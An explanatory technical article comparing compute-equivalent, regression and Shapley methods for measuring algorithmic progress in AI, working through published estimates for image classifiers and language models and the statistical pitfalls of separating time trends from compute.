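# Production-function regressions and Shapley decompositions as alternatives to compute-equivalent measures of AI progress

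## How progress is expressed in compute, and what the alternatives measure

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in what a system achieves with a fixed amount of compute and data. Researchers usually report it as a compute equivalent, which is how much more compute the old methods would need to match the new ones. They can also account for progress with a regression, which relates performance to compute, data, model size and time across many systems, or with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint gain among the factors that produced it.

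### Compute, performance and the law that links them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Developers often don't disclose this figure, so outsiders estimate it. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

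Performance has no such common unit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test items that a system gets right. Chess programs have Elo ratings, computed from the results of games, and optimization solvers are compared by how long they take to solve problems.

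A scaling law is an equation for how loss falls as an input grows. In its simplest form, with compute as the only input, it reads

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. Suppose a better algorithm lowers $A$ to $A'$ without changing $E$ or $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal shows that the old algorithm needs $(A/A')^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute to match the new one, and this ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. With an exponent of 0.1, a method that cuts the removable part of the loss by 10% is equivalent to a 2.9-fold increase in compute, so an advance that looks small in loss can look large in compute. The gain is the same at every level of compute only when both algorithms have the same exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes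 the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$, where the new algorithm with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with $C$.

"Algorithmic" is a loose word for this progress, because most studies cannot separate a better architecture from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" instead, on the view that data quality may account for most of the measured gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both the fall in compute needed for a given capability and the rise in capability at a given compute budget. Most of the literature reports the fall in compute, which is a pure ratio, whereas the rise in capability is expressed in the units of whatever scale measures it.

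### The AlexNet case

The best-known conversion comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They started from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the version they used had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They held that accuracy fixed and looked for the least compute any later network had used to reach it, retraining most of the candidates from public code.

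Hernandez and Brown calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image, the images per epoch (one pass through the training set), and the number of epochs the network needed to match AlexNet's performance. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. EfficientNet-b0 therefore needed 44 times less compute, with about 22 times fewer epochs and half the operations per image. Hernandez and Brown estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

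The share of the savings that came from fewer passes over the data, rather than less work per pass, varied a good deal between models. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, needed more than twice as many operations per image, but it learned in so few epochs that its training took 4.3 times less compute overall.

Hernandez and Brown also calculated effective compute by multiplying the algorithmic factor by the growth in physical compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency on the AlexNet task improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They called this the more speculative part of their work, since it applies a factor measured on one image task to systems that played Go or translated text.

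*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It gives a simple illustration using the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The compute needed to reach that loss fell 700-fold by 2026, halving about every nine months.

### Why researchers convert, and what the conversion needs

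Raw performance gains can't be ranked across fields because they are measured in different units. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates the improvement associated with ten times more computing power in several domains. It was 242 Elo points in chess, a third of a degree of accuracy in weather predictions three days ahead, and 6.7 points on a 100-point measure of structural match in protein folding. Even on a single metric, equal gains can differ in significance. Hernandez and Brown note that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a far greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%.

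Compute equivalents express every advance as a factor of compute saved, which makes progress in fields such as translation and vision comparable. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, matched an earlier translation system with 61 times less compute after three years, meaning efficiency doubled every six months. For mixed-integer programming (optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers), they held hardware fixed, timed successive versions of commercial solvers, and found that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years. Ho and colleagues plot such doubling times for linear programming, logic solvers, vision and language on one axis.

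Expressing progress in compute requires two conditions that raw figures do not have to meet. The first is that some amount of compute must exist at which the old method reaches the new performance. Hernandez and Brown met this condition by measuring progress towards a level AlexNet had already attained, but this leaves out advances that made a capability possible for the first time. They suggest that DQN, an early game-playing network, could easily have needed at least a thousand times more compute to play Go at the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, and they suspect that their factor of 44 badly understates progress for this reason. The same problem arises with solvers. The mixed-integer benchmark stopped each run at 30,000 seconds and recorded that time for any problem still unsolved, which understates the time needed by old solvers that would have run for longer,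 perhaps indefinitely.

The estimated rate of progress can also depend heavily on the choice of accuracy threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet (counting only the first guess) halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every 0.67 months, a difference of more than a factor of ten. Old methods can reach a low threshold with a little more compute, so better algorithms save little there, but old methods may be almost unable to reach a high threshold however much compute they use. Hernandez and Brown had also checked for this effect by using a second, higher accuracy, that of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and got a halving time of 17 months instead of 16. The two findings can be reconciled because, in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates, the halving time falls only to 5.4 months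 at 84% accuracy. Most of the drop occurs between 84% and 88%, close to the best that any system of the time could do. The choice of threshold therefore matters most at the frontier, where people most want to know the rate.

Small decisions about training also affect the estimate. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its makers had stopped there, the headline estimate of the efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

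### A regression with a time trend

A regression uses data from many systems, whereas the threshold method uses only the few that set records. The analyst records each system's performance, compute, data, size and release date, then fits an equation that gives performance as a function of the other variables. Economists call this a production function. The date term, called the time trend, captures how performance changes from year to year with the measured inputs held fixed, and the analyst interprets it as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues liken the usual estimates to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left over after counting labour and capital. A residual includes everything the analyst failed to measure, so the time trend may reflect more than algorithmic progress. One problem, raised by Whitfill (2025) in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates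 of Algorithmic Progress*, is that developers may choose their compute according to how good their algorithms are.

A time trend is measured in performance per year, but dividing it by the estimated effect of compute converts it to a doubling time. Ho and colleagues did this with more than 200 evaluations of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A regression can therefore replace the threshold method and still produce a compute-equivalent measure. It does not require choosing a threshold, but in its usual form it assumes that the rate of progress is the same at every level of performance.

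### A Shapley division of the gain

A fitted equation can be used to estimate how much of the improvement from AlexNet to a modern image classifier came from algorithms. One can start with AlexNet's date, compute and data, replace them with the modern values one at a time, and record the predicted gain at each step. As Erdil and Besiroglu explain, the credit each factor receives depends on the order of the replacements. New algorithms may add one amount at AlexNet's modest compute and a different amount once compute has grown, because part of the gain comes from the interaction between the two changes. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives percentages that add up to the whole gain without converting anything into compute. For the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, Erdil and Besiroglu credit algorithms with 65%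 of the improvement in accuracy and compute with 35%. These percentages depend on the accuracy of the equation, since most of the intermediate systems, such as AlexNet's algorithms on a modern compute budget, never existed and their scores have to be predicted from the equation.

### A rate, a share of a gain, a share of variance

The methods yield three kinds of number that people often confuse. One is a doubling time, which describes how fast algorithms improve. It does not measure how much they mattered relative to other inputs, because that also depends on how fast those inputs grew. For example, Hernandez and Brown's figures allow two comparisons in which algorithms improved at about the same pace. Algorithms supply 61% of the growth in effective compute when their 44-fold gain is combined with the 11-fold gain from Moore's law, but only 20% when their 25-fold gain to 2018 is combined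 with the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs. Both shares are calculated in logarithms so that the factors add.

The 61% and 20% figures are the shares of growth in effective compute attributed to algorithms. The 65% figure for ResNet-50 is instead a share of the gain in accuracy points. The two kinds of share can differ because doubling effective compute adds less accuracy near the top of the scale than in the middle.

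A variance share measures how much of the difference among observed systems a factor statistically explains, so it depends heavily on which systems are in the sample. If every model in a data set came out in the same month, the release date would explain none of the variance, however fast algorithms were improving. The same would be true of compute if every model had used the same amount.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports all three kinds of figure for 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and scored on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Algorithmic progress shared across developers raised effective compute 7.5-fold between the first period and the last, equivalent to a doubling about every seven months if spread evenly. But shared progress contributed 0.7, or 28%, of the 2.5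 gain in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) between the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Larger compute contributed 2.9, which exceeds the total gain because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B did relative to other Meta models. Shared progress explains only 3% to 10% of the variance in scores, depending on the sample, while compute explains 32% in the full set. Any of these figures for shared progress could be called "the contribution of algorithms", so the phrase is ambiguous unless the measure is named.

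Published work sometimes confuses shares of the variation among systems with shares of improvement over time. Thompson and colleagues write in their summary that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the performance improvements in five domains. But those figures come from an analysis of variance, so they are shares of the variation among systems. Finding the share of improvement over time would need a separate calculation.

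The distinctions matter most when comparing domains. Vision and language have almost the same estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithms double effective compute about every nine months in Erdil and Besiroglu's study of vision and about every eight in Ho and colleagues' study of language, with widely overlapping intervals. But vision seems to be ahead when progress is measured by Shapley shares. Algorithms account for 25% to 70% of the accuracy gains in vision, while Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 5% to 40% of the performance gains in language. It is therefore an open question whether compute equivalents, regressions and Shapley values would rank language, vision, chess and optimization solvers in the same order. If they don't, a statement such as "algorithms matter more in this field than in that one" has no meaning apart from the method used to reach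 it.

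## Regressing performance on compute, data, model size and time

The regression takes its form from the production function that economists fit to firms and countries. In the best-known version, output $Y$ depends on labour $L$ and capital $K$:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}$$

The remaining factor, $A$, is productivity, or how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that an analyst can fit to data:

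$$\ln Y = \ln A + \alpha \ln L + \beta \ln K$$

Nobody observes $A$ directly, so analysts infer it as a residual.

For AI, performance $P$ takes the place of output, and compute $C$ and data $D$ take the place of labour and capital. If productivity grows at a constant rate $\gamma$, so that $A = A_0e^{\gamma t}$, the equation becomes

$$\ln P = \ln A_0 + \gamma t + \alpha \ln C + \beta \ln D$$

A language model's training compute is about $6ND$, where $N$ is model size and $D$ is the amount of training data, so any two of the three quantities determine the third. A regression therefore cannot separate the effects of all three, and every study has to choose which to include as inputs.

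### Why the regression yields a compute equivalent

The coefficient $\gamma$ is the gain in log performance from one more year, and $\alpha$ is the gain from one more unit of log compute. Suppose a year passes while performance and data stay the same. Better algorithms push the right-hand side up by $\gamma$, so compute must fall far enough to cancel the rise:

$$\gamma\,dt + \alpha\,d\ln C = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\frac{d\ln C}{dt} = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}$$

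The compute needed to reach a fixed performance therefore shrinks at a rate of $\gamma/\alpha$ a year, and effective compute grows at the same rate. Substituting effective compute, defined as $C_{\text{eff}} = C\,e^{(\gamma/\alpha)t}$, into the equation removes the date, so performance depends only on effective compute and data. Effective compute doubles every $(\alpha/\gamma)\ln 2$ years. For example, if one year adds as much performance as two doublings of compute, effective compute doubles every six months.

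The original production function suits AI badly, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and loss can't fall below its floor. The derivation needs much less, though. It works for any equation of the form

$$P = F(\gamma t + \alpha \ln C,\; D)$$

where $F$ rises with its first argument. Researchers can bend the curve however they like to fit bounded scores, provided that time and log compute enter through the same sum. The units of performance also cancel, since rescaling them multiplies both coefficients by the same number.

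The estimated rate of progress is most vulnerable to errors in its denominator, the compute coefficient $\alpha$. If the estimate of $\alpha$ is half the true value, the estimated doubling time is also halved and the annual growth factor is squared, so threefold annual growth looks like ninefold. Anything that distorts $\alpha$, including the selection bias that Whitfill describes, therefore distorts the estimated rate of progress.

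The simple equation also can't show which input the new algorithms use better. The term $e^{\gamma t}$ could multiply compute, as above, or it could multiply data at a rate of $\gamma/\beta$, and the predictions would be identical. Distinguishing the two cases requires an equation that doesn't simply multiply compute and data together.

### Image classifiers: a product of two curves

Erdil and Besiroglu built such an equation for 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Leaving out the noise term, it is

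$$P = \sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)$$

$$u = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{Year}-2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}}\ln(\text{compute})$$

$$v = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(\text{Year}-2012) + \beta_{\text{data}}\ln(\text{data})$$

Here $P$ is accuracy on the first guess, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data caps accuracy. Even with unlimited compute, when $\sigma(u)$ is close to 1, accuracy can't exceed $\sigma(v)$. Each term has its own time trend, so the fit can show whether progress came from better use of compute or better use of data.

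When both terms are close to 1, the equation reduces to a scaling law. The error rate is then roughly the sum of two quantities, one that falls as a power of compute and one that falls as a power of data, and both shrink each year. Erdil and Besiroglu used compute where language-model scaling laws often have model size, because compute fitted their data better.

They took at most three networks from any one paper. They left out later re-implementations of old networks because they considered the reported performance unreliable, and networks designed by automated search because these probably scale differently. Few papers reported training compute, so they estimated it, mainly by the same kind of multiplication Hernandez and Brown used.

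There were too few networks to estimate all the coefficients reliably. Fitting without constraints gave unrealistic values for the effect of training data in about 5% of simulated data sets. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used priors, in the form of a penalty that keeps each coefficient near zero unless the observations support a value further away. They set the penalty's strength by testing how well the equation predicted the performance of networks left out of the fit. The penalty affects both coefficients in the ratio $\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha_{\text{compute}}$, so it isn't obvious whether it raises or lowers the final estimate.

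The fitted time coefficient on the compute side is 0.159 and the compute coefficient is 0.154. The fit is easy to check for AlexNet because Erdil and Besiroglu measured compute and data relative to AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero. The constants are 0.889 and 1.783, which give a predicted accuracy of $0.71 \times 0.86$, or 61%. The actual accuracy was about 63%. Moving the date forward a year with the same compute and data raises the prediction by 2.9 percentage points, while doubling the compute without changing the date raises it by 1.8.

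Dividing 0.159 by 0.154 gives 1.03, the yearly growth of effective compute in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu state this ratio as 100.96% a year. Read as an ordinary percentage, that would mean a doubling every 12 months, but as a logarithmic rate it means a doubling in a little over eight. The point estimates give

$$\frac{0.154}{0.159}\times \ln 2 \times 12 \approx 8.1 \text{ months}$$

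The published doubling time is 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40. It is longer than the central estimate because it averages the doubling times from bootstrap samples, which are data sets made by drawing networks at random from the real one, with repeats. The time coefficient is in the denominator of the doubling time, so a few low values lengthen the average far more than high values shorten it. The interval for that coefficient runs from 0.028 to 0.212. With the compute coefficient held at 0.154, the lower end implies a doubling time of 46 months and the upper end 6 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that the bootstrap distributions are lopsided and have more than one peak, since quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well.

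The time coefficient for data is only 0.019, and its interval includes zero. New vision algorithms seem to have used compute more efficiently, but there is no clear change in how efficiently they used data.

The equation assumes a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate a separate algorithmic level for each year, but most of their networks came from the later years, so the early estimates would have been too noisy. They caution against concluding that the pace was constant.

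### Language models: effective parameters and effective data

For language, Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It splits a model's loss into a floor, a part due to having too few parameters $N$, and a part due to having too little data $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}$$

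Ho and colleagues replaced $N$ and $D$ with effective quantities that grow over time even when the physical ones do not:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{(\alpha_{\text{year}}/\alpha_{\text{param}})(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{(\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta_{\text{data}})(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference year. Both growth rates are a time coefficient divided by an input coefficient, as in the general derivation, and each has its own doubling time:

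$$T_N = \frac{\alpha_{\text{param}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2, \qquad T_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{data}}}{\beta_{\text{year}}}\ln 2$$

Since compute is about $6ND$, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the other two rates. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, so

$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N}+\frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

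Ho and colleagues gathered data from about 200 papers and ran 25 evaluations themselves. They collected more than 400 models tested on three standard collections of text: two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. Only 231 models had a known date, size, amount of training data and perplexity. The team tried 15 versions of the equation at six strengths of penalty, or about 90 combinations. The versions differed in whether algorithms improved the use of parameters, data or both, and in which coefficients could vary between the text collections. Some also let the scaling exponents change over time. To compare the combinations, the team repeatedly fitted each to all but one of the models and predicted the performance of the model left out.

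They chose version 7, in which $A$ and $B$ differ between the text collections while the exponents and rates of progress are shared. It explained about 91% of the variance in held-out results. Version 10 predicted slightly better, but it needed two more coefficients and gave each text collection its own rate of progress. Most versions set the floor $E$ to zero because it could not be estimated reliably from the data. Including it changed the doubling time only slightly.

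The preprint of March 2024 gives a doubling time of 8.4 months for the preferred version. The later version, for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, gives 6.1 months. The intervals in the two summaries also look very different, at about 5 to 14 months in the preprint and about 2 to 22 months in the conference version, but they describe different estimates. The first belongs to the preferred equation alone, while the second pools several equations and is a 90% interval instead of a 95% one. Comparing like with like, at 95% throughout, gives a smaller change:

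| Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Pooled over several equations | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Ho and colleagues attribute the revisions to correcting errors in the data and changing how they pooled the estimates. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty, which could include the same equation several times. The conference version used each equation once, at its best penalty, and so represented the disagreement between equations more fully. The pooled interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, equivalent to between 64-fold and 1.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute, is the better guide to what the study established. Epoch AI adds that Whitfill found a bug in the original code, though fixing it made little difference to the numbers.

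The revised coefficients attribute nearly all the progress to more efficient use of data. The time coefficient is about 0.001 in magnitude for parameters and 0.038 for data. Dividing 0.038 by the data exponent of 0.030 gives a growth rate of about 1.27 a year and a doubling time of about 6.6 months, close to the published median of 6.1. This looks like the opposite of the result for vision, but the split between parameters and data is fragile. Across bootstrap samples, one time coefficient tends to fall when the other rises, and Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains to parameters. The total is more stable than either part, so the study provides much stronger evidence about effective compute than about whether models came to use their parameters or their data better.

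The estimated exponents are also a concern because they are the denominators. The fitted loss falls with compute with an exponent of roughly −1/20, which is close to an early estimate by Kaplan and colleagues but far from Hoffmann and colleagues' values of about −0.3. Ho and colleagues think the range of their data may be responsible. About 80% of the models with known compute used between $4\times10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ operations, and the two earlier scaling laws have similar slopes over much of that range.

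Most of the alternatives Ho and colleagues tried gave doubling times between 4.5 and 6.1 months. These included accounting for vocabulary size and for similarities among models from the same paper, and restricting the sample to models trained on the benchmark's own training text. Changing the definition of data had a larger effect. The main analysis counts the distinct tokens in the training set. Counting every token the model processed, including repeats, cuts the median doubling time to 3.0 months. If models with an unknown number of passes are also assumed to have made just one, the median falls to 1.7 months, with an interval that includes no progress. Ho and colleagues distrust those figures because some models went over the same text hundreds of times, and models learn less from each repetition. Discounting the repeats raises the median to 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how the unknown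 cases are handled.

Ho and colleagues found slower progress when they applied the threshold method to the same data. The compute needed to match one reference model, Megatron-LM, halved every 11.7 months, and for another, ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months. Both figures fall within the pooled interval, but each is based on a handful of models.

### Replacing the trend with periods

A straight trend forces each year to contribute equally. Mertens and colleagues avoided this by using dummy variables, which equal 1 for models in a given group and 0 for all others. Their equation for 809 language models is

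$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of model $i$'s score on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for random guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the effect of the model's release period, $\nu_j$ is the effect of its developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The three periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The first is the baseline, so its effect is zero by definition.

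A period effect converts to compute in the same way as a time trend. Mertens and colleagues ask what factor $M$ would have to multiply compute by to raise the log-odds by $\delta_t$. Since $\beta_c\log_{10}M$ must equal $\delta_t$, the answer is $M = 10^{\delta_t/\beta_c}$. The compute coefficient is 0.789, so ten times more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. The effect of the last period is 0.692, which gives

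$$M = 10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

The effect of the middle period is 0.702, equivalent to a factor of 7.8. On these estimates, all of the shared progress happened between the first and second of the three periods. A linear trend would have spread the gain evenly over the whole span. Mertens and colleagues also tried linear and quadratic trends, but mainly to check their findings about developers, which held up.

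Algorithms may have kept improving after mid-2024. The two period effects have standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13, large enough to allow a moderate gain or loss between them. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data did not cover the compute these models use while answering. Reasoning models were the main advance of late 2024, so the last period lacks the systems most likely to show progress.

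The developer dummies further narrow what the period effect measures. If one company trains better models than its rivals throughout, its advantage goes into $\nu_j$, and only improvements common to the field go into $\delta_t$. For example, among the smallest models to score at least 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 reached 16.6% in early 2023, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached 18.0% with 50 times less compute. In the regression, shared progress accounts for a factor of 7.5 and Nvidia's advantage over Google for a factor of about 10. The product of these factors exceeds 50 partly because Minitron also scored higher. A regression without developer effects could have counted some of Nvidia's advantage as progress over time.

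The figure of 7.5 also depends heavily on the sample. Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on 122 models from major developers, then on the smaller and larger halves of that group. Applying their conversion formula to the published coefficients gives these gains for the last period:

| Sample | Compute coefficient | Last-period effect | Implied compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
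| Major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger models | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

The period effect for larger models is about three times that for smaller ones, but the implied factor is 30 times as large because the compute coefficient for larger models is less than half that for smaller ones. Algorithms may have helped larger models more, but chance could also explain much of the gap, since each half contains only 61 models and the standard error of the period effect for smaller models is nearly twice the estimate.

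Even the full sample holds less information on compute than its size suggests. Many entries are modified versions of the same base models, and 770 of the models on the main leaderboard behind the data derive from only 211 base models. When a modified version's training data was unknown, Mertens and colleagues assigned it the token count of its base model. They relied on outside estimates of size and training data for 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, but dropping those models did not change the main patterns. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult competition mathematics, shared progress was 11-fold.

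### A common capability index

A single benchmark becomes less able to distinguish models as they approach the top score, which limits how many years a regression can cover. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between them, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 a year.

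*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* then relates capability to compute, $F$, through

$$\text{capability} = k\ln F + b$$

where $b$ stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The value of $k$ comes from three families of Llama models made by Meta. Within a family, every model shares the same training recipe, so differences in capability should reflect compute alone. The average $k$ is 0.168. With that value fixed, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

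Each family contains only four models, and other ways of estimating $k$ give very different answers:

| How $k$ was estimated | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| Llama family | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |
| All models together, no time term | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold |
| All models together, with a time trend | about 0.12 (implied) | 0.37 | 20-fold |

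The last two rows use the same kind of data and differ mainly in whether the regression includes time. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Without a time term, the regression attributes some of the improvement in algorithms to compute, which raises $k$ and lowers the estimate of progress. Adding a time term splits the improvement between compute and time, which rose together, and the regression attributes much more of it to time.

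A smaller $k$ also raises the estimate twice over. It makes each unit of capability worth more compute, and it leaves more of the observed gain for algorithms to explain. A little algebra makes this plain. Capability grows because of physical compute and algorithms together, so the growth rate of the algorithmic part is

$$g_A = \frac{g_{\text{capability}}}{k} - g_C$$

The paper's central figures imply that frontier compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, or 1.5 in natural logarithms. With capability growth of 0.55 and $g_C$ of 1.5, the formula gives a yearly factor of about 2.7 when $k$ is 0.22, about 6 when it is 0.168, and a little over 20 when it is 0.12. Nearly all the disagreement in the table therefore comes from differences in $k$, the return to compute.

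Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same formula to another measure of capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. They divide the growth of that horizon by its sensitivity to compute, then subtract the growth of physical compute. The result is algorithmic progress of 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, or about 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. Unlike the estimates from perplexity, this estimate includes some of the gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

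When converted to yearly growth, the main estimates are closer than their different methods would suggest. The published doubling time for vision implies 2.5-fold growth a year. Ho and colleagues' pooled estimate implies 3-fold growth, and their preferred estimate implies 3.9-fold. The 7.5-fold gain in Mertens and colleagues' study is about 3.5-fold a year when spread evenly between the midpoints of the first and last periods. But the intervals are so wide that this agreement only weakly supports any particular figure. Epoch AI's best guess in its February 2026 overview was higher, at 10-fold a year with an 80% range of 2 to 50, after allowing for post-training.

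*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the older estimates of 8.4 months for language and 9 months for vision, which it converts to growth rates of 0.99 and 0.92 a year. The revised estimate of 6.1 months for language would raise the language rate to 1.36, widening a gap between the two fields that had looked negligible.

Using a different kind of regression, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found much less change over time in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, of which they evaluated 2,000 themselves. At each level of pre-training compute, they fitted an upper boundary that few models' scores exceed, rather than the average score. They estimated this boundary from earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share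 of later models under the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected share, but in mathematical reasoning the boundary kept advancing. These results do not rule out the progress found in the other studies, since typical models can catch up with the best even when the best attainable score at a given compute barely changes. However, a time trend fitted to all models would count that catching up as algorithmic progress.

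## Separating the effect of time from the effect of compute

A regression can distinguish better algorithms from bigger training runs only if the two don't rise together, and for most of the deep-learning era they did. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. A typical model from 2022 therefore had both newer algorithms and far more compute than one from 2019, so comparing the two can't show which advantage mattered. The regression relies instead on models of the same date that used different amounts of compute. These isolate the effect of compute, and the regression attributes the remaining improvement between years to time.

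To make this exact, write the logarithm of a model's compute as

$$c = \rho t + v$$

where $\rho$ is the yearly growth of log compute and $v$ is how far the model's compute lies above or below the norm for its date. If every developer used exactly the normal amount, $v$ would always be zero, and many different splits between compute and time would fit the data equally well. Some variation in $v$ makes the split possible, but a little variation gives a poor estimate. If the date accounts for 90% of the variance in log compute, the standard error of the compute coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if the same spread of compute were unrelated to the date.

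Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scaling and algorithmic improvements arrived together in their data, which is also sparse before 2017. When they estimated the rate of progress from only the 127 non-transformer models, the central doubling time was 8.8 months, close to the preprint's main estimate. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative doubling time would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

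More data would reduce this kind of uncertainty, but the problem that Whitfill raised in August 2025 would remain in a data set of any size.

### When compute depends on the quality of the algorithm

A regression with only a time trend treats all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given date. Epoch AI, whose researchers led the language study, now calls that assumption clearly false. Differences in algorithm quality distort the estimates mainly if they are related to compute. Whitfill expects that they are, because developers choose how much compute to use after learning how good their algorithms are, perhaps from small experiments.

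Let $y$ be performance, on a scale that rises linearly with log compute:

$$y = \beta c + \gamma t + u$$

Here $u$ is the part of performance due to a model's algorithms being better or worse than the norm for its date. Suppose that it varies with unusual compute:

$$u = \lambda v + e$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is positive if developers with better algorithms use more compute than their contemporaries, and negative if they use less. The remainder, $e$, is unrelated to compute or date. Since $v = c - \rho t$, substitution gives

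$$y = (\beta+\lambda)\,c + (\gamma-\lambda\rho)\,t + e$$

The analyst observes only $y$, $c$ and $t$. However large the sample, the regression therefore returns $\beta+\lambda$ as the effect of compute and $\gamma-\lambda\rho$ as the effect of time. The estimated growth rate of effective compute is

$$\frac{\gamma-\lambda\rho}{\beta+\lambda} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

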